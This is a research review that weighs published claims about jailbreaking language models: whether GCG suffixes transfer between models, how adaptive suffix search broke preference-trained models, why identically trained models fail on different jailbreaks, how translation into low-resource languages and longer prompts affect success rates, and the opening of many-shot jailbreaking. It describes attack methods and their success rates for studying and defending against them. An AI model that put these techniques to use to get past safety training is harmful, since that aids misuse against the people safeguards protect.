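Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) wrote in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that the results from GCG had led to a belief that its suffixes transfer to models in general. "Universal" in the title means across models, not across requests. Meade and colleagues tested the belief on 13 open models, including six with stronger safety training than Vicuna and Guanaco, the models Zou and colleagues had used to build their suffixes.

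They used three of the original sets of source models: Vicuna 7B alone, Vicuna 7B and 13B, and both of these with two Guanaco models. For each set, they ran GCG three times, which shows whether a good suffix was typical or a lucky find. Their measure was the change in ASR:

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

Meade and colleagues also judged responses with Llama Guard, a model that classifies them as harmful or harmless, instead of checking for keywords. They did not check whether the harmful responses would be useful to an attacker. Their tests used the same 25 requests that GCG had used in its search, which should have made the attacks more likely to succeed.

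The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-7B-beta. Since the formula turns negative changes into zeros, a mean of zero implies that none of the suffixes raised the success rate. The suffixes transferred to some extent to two models with weaker safety training, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B, but a third, OpenChat-3.5, resisted them. Building the suffixes on better-defended models did not help. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, even though the same company trained both.

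With only 25 requests, the test could miss weak transfer. A suffix that works on 2% of requests, roughly the original result for Claude 2, would fail on all 25 about 60% of the time (0.98^25 ≈ 0.60). But a suffix as effective as the best ones were on GPT-3.5 would almost certainly have worked at least once.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret because Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. The original claim may therefore have been true of GPT-4 in July 2023 and stopped being true soon afterwards. Meade and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the original ones, and that suffixes which transfer to well-defended models may exist. They object that GCG does not reliably find such suffixes. They later gave their paper a milder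 title.

The claim that suffixes work across *requests* has held up better, though few suffixes work on nearly all requests. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes built on weakly defended models usually worked on new requests too, including requests for kinds of harm the search had not covered. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) built 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma model, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

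The broad claim that one attack works on many models still circulates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes transfer as "a major vulnerability" because attackers can build universal attacks on open models and use the same inputs on larger commercial ones. In late 2026, Wu and colleagues built attacks on Qwen2.5 14B for *JailBound* and sent them unchanged to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they succeeded 20.8% of the time. The attacks succeeded considerably more often on several open models outside the Qwen family. Wu and colleagues suggest that filters around the commercial model, its size and its safety training may explain the difference, but their test cannot separate these factors.

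The 2023 claim has therefore held up in a narrower form. Attacks developed on one model often work on some others, especially closely related models and those with weak safety training, but they do not work reliably on every model.

### A second prediction, in the retest itself

Meade and colleagues also compared two types of safety training. Some of their models had learned only by imitating good answers, while others had gone through preference training, which is based on comparing answers and includes RLHF. In their abstract, they describe the preference-trained models as "extremely hard to jailbreak even when the trigger is optimized directly" on them, where "trigger" means a suffix.

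They had some evidence for this. On Llama 2 13B Chat, even suffixes built on that model raised the ASR by only 4 points on average. They also trained a plain Llama 2 7B model to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. Without an attack, the copy gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 0% for the original. But GCG broke the copy much faster and more often than the original. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests but not to resist attacks, so a team that tested it only without attacks would have thought it about as safe as the original.

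But a failed search shows only that one method failed within one time limit. Meade and colleagues stopped each run after 24 hours, and many of the runs on preference-trained models had not succeeded once by then. Other teams had already done better with the same method, GCG. Zou and colleagues reported that a suffix built on Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 84% of new requests, while HarmBench measured a 31.8% success rate for GCG on that model. The requests, judges and search settings differed, so the three results don't establish how strong GCG is, but they show that a low figure from one set of runs is weak evidence that a model is robust.

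Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion gave a much clearer answer the same month in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). Their attacks were adaptive, meaning tailored to a particular target. They combined a hand-written prompt with a random search for a suffix, guided by the probabilities that the model assigned to the first word of its reply. For harder requests, they started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one.

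The attack succeeded on all 50 test requests against Llama 2 Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B, and against Gemma 7B. These models include two of the three on which the transferred suffixes had never worked. A response counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest possible score. The researchers also read the responses and found many false positives only on Claude 2.1. The search could take thousands of steps, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can search for as long as they like.

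The claim that preference-trained models are extremely hard to jailbreak has failed. A narrower finding still holds, that GCG often struggled to jailbreak these models within a day of computing. Similarly, HarmBench's researchers trained a 7B model to resist GCG, but Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on it with a different style of prompt.

Their results on transfer agree with those of Meade and colleagues. They conclude that "no single method can generalize across all target models", and had to choose different prompts and techniques for different models. Transfer was still useful as a starting point. An attack developed on GPT-4 Turbo worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, and suffixes found on Llama 2 7B worked to some extent on the 13B version, where Meade and colleagues had seen no transfer. A safety team that only replays attacks from other models will therefore catch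 some weaknesses, but it can't conclude much when those attacks fail.

### Models with the same training

Models from different developers differ in data, design and safety training, and any of these could explain why an attack works on one and not on another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences. They started from 75 existing models with one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text). The three were pretrained with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order in which it reads the text. Chang and colleagues then gave two separate copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models.

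They sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, drew 20 responses to each, and recorded how often the model did not refuse. For any two models, they then calculated the correlation between the two lists of rates. It is 1 if the prompts that work best on one model are also the ones that work best on the other, in the same proportions. With only 20 responses per prompt, chance alone would keep even two identical models below 1, so they applied a standard correction:

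corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and each ρ measures how closely a model's results agree with a repeat measurement of the same model. If both ρ values are 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.93 becomes 0.98.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Non-refusal on the first model's weakest prompts, relative to the first model | Leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
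|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 26.6% |

Squaring the correlation between two lists gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. That share is about 97% for two models from the same pretraining run, 66% for models from separate runs on the same data, and 61% for models from separate runs on different data. Most of the drop comes from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data as well lowers the share by only about 5 more percentage points.

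Even keeping the seed did not help much. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, and models from these three runs correlated at only 0.844. The two new runs used the same hardware and software, so they differed only in tiny variations in how the chips carried out the calculations, which were apparently enough to change the result of training.

The data did affect how often models failed to refuse, accounting for about 49% of the differences in the overall rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. All three estimates are very uncertain. So a developer who changes the data may well make a model safer overall but learn little about which jailbreaks will still work.

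### Common transfer, unstable rankings

The third column of the table shows ordinary transfer. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. A model trained on the same data in a different run failed to refuse them about 93% as often as the first.

Rankings were much less stable. Some of the prompts came from 91 templates, fixed texts that can wrap any harmful request. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

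These results are compatible. Suppose template A works on 70% of requests to one model and template B on 66%. On a sibling model, A might work on 64% and B on 67%. Both attacks have transferred almost completely, but their ranking has reversed. Several of the 91 templates are probably close to the top, so small changes can alter which one ranks first. The measurements were also noisy, because each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts. This helps explain why the top template changed in a third of pairs even when both models came from the same pretraining run.

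Noise and near-ties don't explain all the reversals, however. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order almost always held on another model from the same run, but it reversed a quarter of the time on a model from a different run. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between runs. If a benchmark tests only one model, an attack may therefore rank strongest because of chance in that model's training.

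There is much stronger evidence that some transfer between models is common than that the same attack works best on every model. The most effective attack differed among these small models, and the 2023 results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already suggested that it varies by model. Defenders who block the top attack in a published ranking may therefore leave their own model open to the attack that works best on it.

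Chang and colleagues fixed their main predictions before running the experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance pattern. But they counted non-refusals without checking whether they contained anything harmful, and their judge missed many refusals. The judge put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. Such errors can make two models look more alike than they are, because the judge may wrongly count the same sort of response on both. The 93% figure may therefore be too high. The main difference still appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand.

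The 93% figure also isn't an estimate of transfer between different companies' models. Transfer should be easier in this test because all 150 models shared one basic design and one safety-training procedure, and because the jailbreaks were existing prompts rather than suffixes that GCG had fitted to one of the models.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to large models. The effect of a new pretraining run was similar at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but leading commercial models are far larger and have much more safety training. The extra safety training might make separate runs more alike, or it might leave only a few weaknesses that differ from run to run. Finding out would require pretraining a large model several times, and developers rarely have a reason to pay for that.

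## The 2023 claim that rare languages get past safety training

A low-resource language is one with little text in developers' pretraining data. It may still have many speakers. Some researchers count Bengali as low-resource, though it has about 285 million. Large models learn something of these languages anyway, but in 2023 developers concentrated their safety training on English. If the mismatched generalization hypothesis is right and gaps in safety training cause jailbreaks, a model might refuse a harmful request in English and comply with the same request in Zulu. An attacker would need only a translation service, and would not have to obtain a copy of the model or search for a suffix.

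### Two tests of the same GPT-4

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested this on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had published alongside GCG. They used Google Translate to translate each request into twelve languages, sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as on topic, a refusal or unclear. Unclear answers included nonsense, misreadings of the request, and cases where GPT-4 only translated the request into English. The table gives percentages of the 520 requests.

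| Language | On topic | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |
| Any of these four low-resource languages | 79.04 | | |
| Any of four medium-resource languages | 21.92 | | |
| Any of four high-resource languages | 10.96 | | |

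The abstract leads with the 79%, which assumes an attacker who tries all four low-resource languages on every request. The average for a single one was about 35%. If the four attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been:

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 84%

So the combined figure is roughly what four tries at these rates should produce. Comparing the three groups is still fair, because each had four tries. Comparing the combined figure with other jailbreaks is less fair, because a popular role-play prompt got only one try per request. It worked on 56% of requests, slightly more than Zulu did.

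Refusals fell much more than on-topic answers rose. GPT-4 refused 99% of the English requests and under 5% of the Hmong ones, but two-thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear. Yong and colleagues did not count these unclear answers as successes, though a keyword judge probably would have counted most of them.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test at about the same time. They call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their test set, MultiJail, consists of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. Most of the requests came from the conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. Deng and colleagues sent the set to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged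 the answers from English translations, labelling each one safe, unsafe or invalid. In a pilot, its labels agreed closely with people's.

They tested two scenarios. In the first, which they call unintentional, a person simply asks in their own language. In the second, an attacker adds an English role-play jailbreak to the translated request. These are the percentages of unsafe answers, averaged over the three languages in each group:

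| Model and scenario | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, translation only | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 |
| GPT-4, translation only | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 |
| ChatGPT, with English jailbreak | 72.06 | 81.90 | 81.48 | 79.37 |
| GPT-4, with English jailbreak | 28.25 | 40.21 | 37.14 | 44.76 |

With translation alone, unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. With the jailbreak added, that gap nearly disappeared on GPT-4 and reversed slightly on ChatGPT. *Minionese* (2026), a later paper on multilingual safety, says the study found a threefold gap "across both unintentional and intentional jailbreak scenarios", which is wrong for the intentional scenario.

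Even in the first scenario, the rate of unsafe answers did not consistently follow a language's resource level. On ChatGPT, Bengali alone accounted for most of the low-resource figure, with 28.25% unsafe answers. Swahili had 7.94%, the same as Vietnamese, which counts as high-resource, and well below Thai at 18.10%. The three low-resource languages were closer together on GPT-4, at 12.70% for Bengali, 11.43% for Javanese and 6.35% for Swahili.

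Most of the difference between the 79% and 10% figures for GPT-4 comes from the number of tries and the choice of languages. Where the two studies tested the same language on GPT-4, their results were often close. Attacks in Bengali succeeded 13.3% of the time in one study and 12.7% in the other, and attacks in Arabic 3.7% and 3.5%, even though the studies used different requests, translators and judges. The very high rates came from Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which Deng and colleagues did not test. The studies also sort languages differently. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as medium-resource, and attacks in Bengali succeeded more often than those in any other language in that group.

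The claim that 2023 models refused less reliably in rare languages has *held*. The size of the gap depended heavily on the language.

### Whether the answers were any use

In their abstract, Yong and colleagues write that GPT-4 provided "actionable items" 79% of the time, but their labels required only that an answer engage with the request. They illustrated the result with a Scots Gaelic example in which GPT-4 appeared to begin instructions for making an explosive, and they cut it off during the first step.

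Souly and colleagues sent the same request, translated with the same service, to the same version of GPT-4 and printed three full answers. All three opened much like the original answer, then listed steps that would suit almost any craft project: planning what you want, gathering materials, putting them together, testing the result and changing whatever doesn't work. None of this would help anyone build a working device. The answers were on topic and contained no refusal, so they would count as successes under the original labels, but they would score zero or close to it under the StrongREJECT rubric.

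The printed rerun covers only one request, although Souly and colleagues describe their outputs as "generally vacuous or incoherent". They also included translation among 17 jailbreaks in a larger test with human labels. In a first look, they found that few of the 17 worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so they added a model without safety training to get enough harmful answers. This is further evidence against translation being a very strong attack, but it doesn't give a success rate for translation on GPT-4.

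Yong and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. The English role-play prompt produced more detailed answers than translation did, and they suspected this was because GPT-4 wrote better English than Zulu. They still found that many of the translated answers were coherent and harmful.

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can affect the results of this attack. They translated 50 AdvBench requests into the same four low-resource languages and sent them to Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, giving 150 combinations of request and model. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of the four languages.

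| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Rate | Rank among eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 | 96.0% | First |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% | First |
| Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 4 | 2.7% | Last |

The researchers read the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier had scored. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating translation as the task. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 answers as successes. Since only 19 answers were not translations, at least 21 of those successes must have been.

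Translation seems to have made Vicuna less likely to give harmful answers. According to the Qwen3 judge, 12 of 50 untranslated English requests succeeded with a single answer each, compared with 3 of 50 translated requests, even though the attacker could choose the best of four answers for the translated ones.

None of this refutes the GPT-4 result. Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 8B are all small models, so they may write Zulu or Guarani much worse than GPT-4 did. The main error that Nguyen and colleagues found can't explain the 79% either, because the human labellers in 2023 labelled back-translations as unclear. The 2.7% is also uncertain, because nobody checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, and it was given machine translations, which might have obscured details in a useful answer.

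It is *unresolved* whether the translation attack got usable harmful answers from GPT-4. The 79% is best treated as an upper limit, since it counts empty answers as well as useful ones. A proper retest would score the content of GPT-4's translated answers to all 520 requests, and fluent speakers would check a sample in the original languages.

Weak writing may not protect newer models in the same way. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* lists capability scores of 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili and 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba, depending on the Claude model, compared with 97.4% to 99.5% in German. The tests do not involve harmful requests, but they suggest that the best current models could write a useful answer in a rare language if they failed to refuse.

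### Whether the gap has lasted

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) report that translation alone no longer gets past safety training. They tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English and four African languages: Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. All four African languages are far below the 0.1% line. They took requests from MultiJail, translated them with Google Translate and labelled the answers by hand.

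Harmful answers were rare. Only DeepSeek gave them more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues found for Swahili in 2023, and conclude that newer safeguards have made translation less effective as a jailbreak.

The 83.49% isn't comparable to the 2026 results because it comes from the second scenario, in which the attacker added an English jailbreak to the Swahili request. With translation alone, as in the 2026 test, the 2023 rates were 7.94% for ChatGPT and 6.35% for GPT-4. The Swahili rates under 10% on most models in 2026 therefore don't show improvement, and DeepSeek's 13.0% was higher than both 2023 rates.

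The Zulu results support their conclusion better. Requests in Zulu succeeded 53% of the time with GPT-4 in 2023 and less than 10% of the time with GPT-4o in the new test. The two tests used different requests and labelling standards, and an on-topic answer is easier to get than a harmful one, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Marx and Dunaiski also found no statistically significant effect of language on whether an answer was harmful (p = 0.089), but that is weak evidence that no gap exists. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model. Harmful answers were so rare that a modest difference would have been hard to detect. DeepSeek's 17.4% rate in Zulu represents harmful answers to about eight requests. The test apparently treated all responses as independent, although every language and model received the same requests. A paired test,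 which compares languages request by request, might have been more sensitive.

The choice of requests also matters. Marx and Dunaiski translated each one back into English and kept the 47 that scored more than one standard deviation above the average on three measures of similarity to the original. This rules out badly garbled translations as the reason for the low rates, but requests that machine translation preserves this well may be unusually short or simple.

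In a broader test with clearer results, whether rare languages got past safety training depended on the model. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent 200 HarmBench requests to six models in ten languages, first on their own and then with two known jailbreaks. GPT-4o judged the answers without translating them, and native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in English and the average for three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The jailbreak in the last two columns is a prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned for GPT-4o.

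| Model | Plain, English | Plain, low-resource | Jailbreak, English | Jailbreak, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.8 | 15.0 | 52.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 40.2 | 47.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 49.7 | 94.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 30.2 | 99.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 36.3 | 99.0 | 72.0 |

For plain requests, the gap had almost disappeared on the two commercial models but was very large on the four open ones. Atil and colleagues also ran the same 520 AdvBench requests used in 2023. GPT-4 had given on-topic answers to 13.3% of them in Bengali, while GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8%.

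The abstract describes high-resource languages as "safer under standard queries but more vulnerable to adversarial ones", which fits the results for the three smaller open models. On the other three models, English was much safer than the low-resource languages when the jailbreak was added. None of Claude Sonnet 4's answers were unsafe in English, compared with 47.5% in Swahili. For GPT-4o, the rates were 15.0% in English and 82.0% in Bengali. A developer who tested plain translation and the English jailbreak separately would have missed most of these unsafe answers.

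Widely spoken languages can have the same weakness. With the same jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 45.0% of requests in Chinese and 44.0% in Turkish, while GPT-4o did so for only 5.0% in Turkish. Claude Sonnet 4 usually recognised the jailbreak in English. Developers may have trained these models to recognise known tricks mainly in English, but the study did not test this explanation. The second jailbreak, which rewrites requests as logical formulas, produced no consistent difference between languages on GPT-4o.

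There is little evidence about the newest models. According to Section 8 of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model's responses to harmful requests differed little across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of these languages is rare enough to test the 2023 claim.

The claim has held in a narrower form. By 2025, translating a plain request into a rare language barely helped attackers against GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but it still helped a great deal against widely used open models. Translation could also make a known jailbreak far more effective against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. These results count unsafe answers but don't measure how useful the answers were.

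### Why a rare language might help or hinder an attacker

Yong and colleagues attributed their result to mismatched generalization, but added that they had shown how the attack works, not why. There are at least three possible causes. Safety training may have included too little of the language. The model may understand the language too poorly to notice that the request is harmful. Or machine translation may have made the request milder.

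Bad translation can't be the whole explanation. Native speakers translated the MultiJail requests and a second group checked a sample, yet requests in low-resource languages still got harmful answers about three times as often as those in high-resource languages.

There is some direct evidence for thin coverage. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate safety examples in several languages, then trained it further on them. The average rate of unsafe answers fell by about 6 percentage points, from 10%, for translation alone, and by about 21 points when the attacker added the English jailbreak. There was hardly any gap between languages in the second scenario, so the extra training must have done more than fill in missing languages. The training also made the model less useful, which suggests that some of the improvement came from general caution.

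The amount of available text is a poor guide on its own. Afrikaans and Swahili have the same share of Common Crawl, 0.0095%, but they gave different results when Marx and Dunaiski replayed whole conversations in translation. The conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English, and worked far more often than single requests:

| Language | Harmful, machine translation | Harmful, human attackers |
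|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Here the rarest languages were the least useful to an attacker. Zulu and Xhosa conversations also produced more irrelevant answers and gibberish, so the low success rates don't suggest better safeguards. Across languages, success rose with translation quality, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. These correlations are so strong that they were probably calculated from language averages, and the published averages for the four African languages give a similar value, about 0.87. Four averages can't show whether translation quality or the model's own grasp of the language explains the low success rates, because both tend to be worse for languages with less text.

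To find out, Marx and Dunaiski asked native speakers to correct the first message and then continue the conversation themselves. Success rose by about 12 percentage points in both Zulu and Xhosa. (The paper's conclusion gives gains of about 30% for these languages, which its table does not support.) They take the rise as confirmation that poor translation had held the attack back. But success also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. The human attackers could adapt to the model's replies, which was impossible when conversations were replayed. The gap between English and the two rarest languages was slightly wider with human attackers, so better translation did not close it. Success barely rose in Swahili, but only one person tested it.

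Results from very small models also suggest that a model has to know a language fairly well before an attacker can use it. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated 70 harmful questions into six languages and tested them on 59 models with at most about five billion parameters. The models generally gave more harmful answers in English and other high-resource languages than in rare ones. One version of StableLM 2 answered 75.7% of the questions harmfully in English, 58.6% in Italian, 2.9% in Bengali and none in Swahili. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates to a "capability deficit", meaning that the attack fails because the model can't produce coherent text in the language, not because it refuses.

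That reading is plausible, but some of the zeros look suspicious. Every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model in the study scored exactly 0% in Bengali, although Qwen3's developers list 119 supported languages and Gemma 3's list more than 140. The judge was HarmBench's classifier, which was built on Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English. If it read the answers untranslated, it may have missed harmful ones.

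Both ideas could be right for different models. A rare language would then help an attacker most when a model can write it well enough to answer but has had little safety training in it. Qwen2.5 fits this pattern, because its harmful answers to plain Swahili requests became more common as the models grew:

| Qwen2.5 model | English | Swahili | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.9% | 1.4% | Wang and colleagues |
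| 1.5B | 8.6% | 1.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| 3B | 14.3% | 4.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 7B | 11.5% | 17.0% | Atil and colleagues |
| 14B | 2.0% | 39.5% | Atil and colleagues |

English rates show no such rise. The two studies used different requests and judges, which may partly explain the jump between 3B and 7B, but Swahili rates also rose from 7B to 14B within a single study. On this account, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on plain requests either because their developers had extended safety training to more languages or because the models had become good enough to carry over what they learned in English to other languages. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither company has described the languages in its safety data in enough detail.

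The cause is therefore unresolved, though limited safety training has more support than bad translation. A direct test would take a model that writes Swahili well and give two copies the same amount of safety training, one in English only and the other in both languages. If the English-only copy correctly labeled Swahili requests as harmful but still complied with them, poor understanding could not explain its compliance.

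## The 2023 and 2024 claims that longer prompts weaken safeguards

Three claims about jailbreaks are described as being about "length". The first is that a single prompt works better when it contains more instructions. The second is that a prompt with examples of an assistant complying works better when it has more examples. The third, and broadest, is that any additional text makes a model easier to jailbreak. These claims are easy to confuse because adding instructions or examples also makes a prompt longer.

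All three fit the mismatched generalization hypothesis. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of a research paper, reports that models could read about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text, often part of a word) at the start of 2023, and that some could read a million or more a year later. If safety training still consisted mostly of short requests, it might not carry over to very long ones.

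### Longer single prompts

The earliest evidence came from jailbreaks shared online. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. In the first version of the paper, which covers 666 jailbreak prompts up to May 2023, those on Reddit averaged 502 tokens, compared with 179 for ordinary prompts. The current version covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts up to December 2023, with an average of 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts.

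The two versions seem to contradict each other on how jailbreaks changed over time. In the first, Shen and colleagues reported that jailbreak prompts were getting shorter, and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) repeated this. In the current version, they replaced that result and reported that prompts are getting longer each month. The trends probably differ because the first version covers only January to April 2023, while the later data run to the end of the year.

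Neither trend shows whether length helps. In the first version, Shen and colleagues attributed the extra length to attackers generally needing more instructions to confuse the model. They also suggested that the newer, shorter prompts performed better because they were more toxic. Both explanations are plausible, but the first implies that length helps, while the second implies that shorter prompts can work better.

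Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested the link with success directly. They call the idea that longer prompts work better "a hypothetical intuition", based on the observation that models tend to reject short, simple harmful requests. They gathered 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites, combined them with harmful requests and drew five responses to each combination. Human annotators scored every response from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer). Yu and colleagues then calculated two measures for each jailbreak prompt:

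- the success rate, which is the share of responses that were not refusals
- the expected maximum harmfulness, which is the highest score among the five responses to a request, averaged over all requests

On ChatGPT, prompt length had a correlation of 0.21 with the success rate and 0.22 with maximum harmfulness. Two rank correlations with the success rate were 0.26 and 0.18. All four results had p < 0.001. Yu and colleagues concluded that longer and more complex prompts "could indeed benefit" a jailbreak, but correlations of 0.21 and 0.22 mean that length accounts for less than 5% of the variation in either measure.

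Their results by type of jailbreak, averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, show how loose the relationship is:

| Type of jailbreak | Average tokens | Success rate | Maximum harmfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | 47 | 21% | 0.71 |
| Structured response | 156 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Role play | 305 | 24% | 0.83 |
| Several strategies combined | 397 | 29% | 0.95 |
| Simulating another AI | 434 | 27% | 0.91 |

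The three longest types of prompt succeeded most often, but prompts of 47 tokens did as well as prompts three times as long. (Only ten prompts disguised the attacker's intent, so that row is the least certain.) The most successful type combined several strategies, which makes a prompt longer. The extra strategies could explain its success even if length has no effect.

Yu and colleagues also left out prompts that forum users had voted down, which could make longer prompts appear more effective even if length made no difference. Suppose people write 100 short prompts and 100 long ones, and 30 of each work. Users vote down none of the prompts that work. They vote down 20 of the 70 short failures, which take less effort to try, and 50 of the 70 long ones. Among the prompts that remain, 30 of 80 short ones work (38%) and 30 of 50 long ones (60%). Different voting habits could instead hide a real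 effect, and nobody knows which habits these users had.

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect when they shortened one of their most effective prompts. Removing every statement that the AI character had no morals, or every statement that it never refused, reduced the success rate by almost half. Replacing these passages with shorter ones reduced it less. This suggests that the prompt depended on the content of those passages, and that much of their length was unnecessary. However, they tested only one prompt, on requests for misinformation, and did not test a version with neutral text added to restore the original length.

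Short jailbreaks can also work very well. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) tested an automated method that rewords a request and compared it with PAIR, an older automated method that writes longer prompts. He also tested jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, taken from groups with average lengths of 288 to 1,043 tokens. Every method had 24 or 25 attempts at each question. The table gives each method's ASR and the average number of words that each automated method added to the original question.

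| Model | Short rewording | PAIR | Long forum jailbreaks | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% (+2.5 words) | 72.8% (+20.1 words) | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4 | 85.4% (+7.9 words) | 84.6% (+41.5 words) | 35.4% | 46.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 83.3% (+19.8 words) | 84.1% (+38.1 words) | 45.6% | 55.9% |

On GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the long forum jailbreaks did worse than asking the question 25 times without an attack. The high success rates without an attack show that many of the questions were mild, such as which stocks to buy. But on a separate set of 50 harmful requests, the short rewordings succeeded 72% to 88% of the time. These figures may be somewhat high, because GPT-3.5 judged the responses and because rewording can soften a request until the answer no longer serves the original purpose.

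The forum jailbreaks probably failed because they were well known, not because they were long. Their attack success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2% on the March 2023 version to 51.3% on the November version, which suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to resist them.

The idea that a jailbreak has to be long has *failed*. Whether extra length makes a given prompt more likely to work is *unresolved*, because the main evidence that it does is a weak correlation among prompts that forum users had already filtered. A proper test would add neutral text to many jailbreaks, including ones that failed, without changing their instructions.

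### More demonstrations

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model that sees several English sentences followed by their French translations will usually translate the next one. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked whether models can pick up harmful behaviour in the same way. Their attack puts many invented exchanges, called shots, before the attacker's real request. In each shot, an assistant answers a harmful question. Earlier researchers had tried this with a few shots, and the longer contexts of 2023 made it possible to use hundreds.

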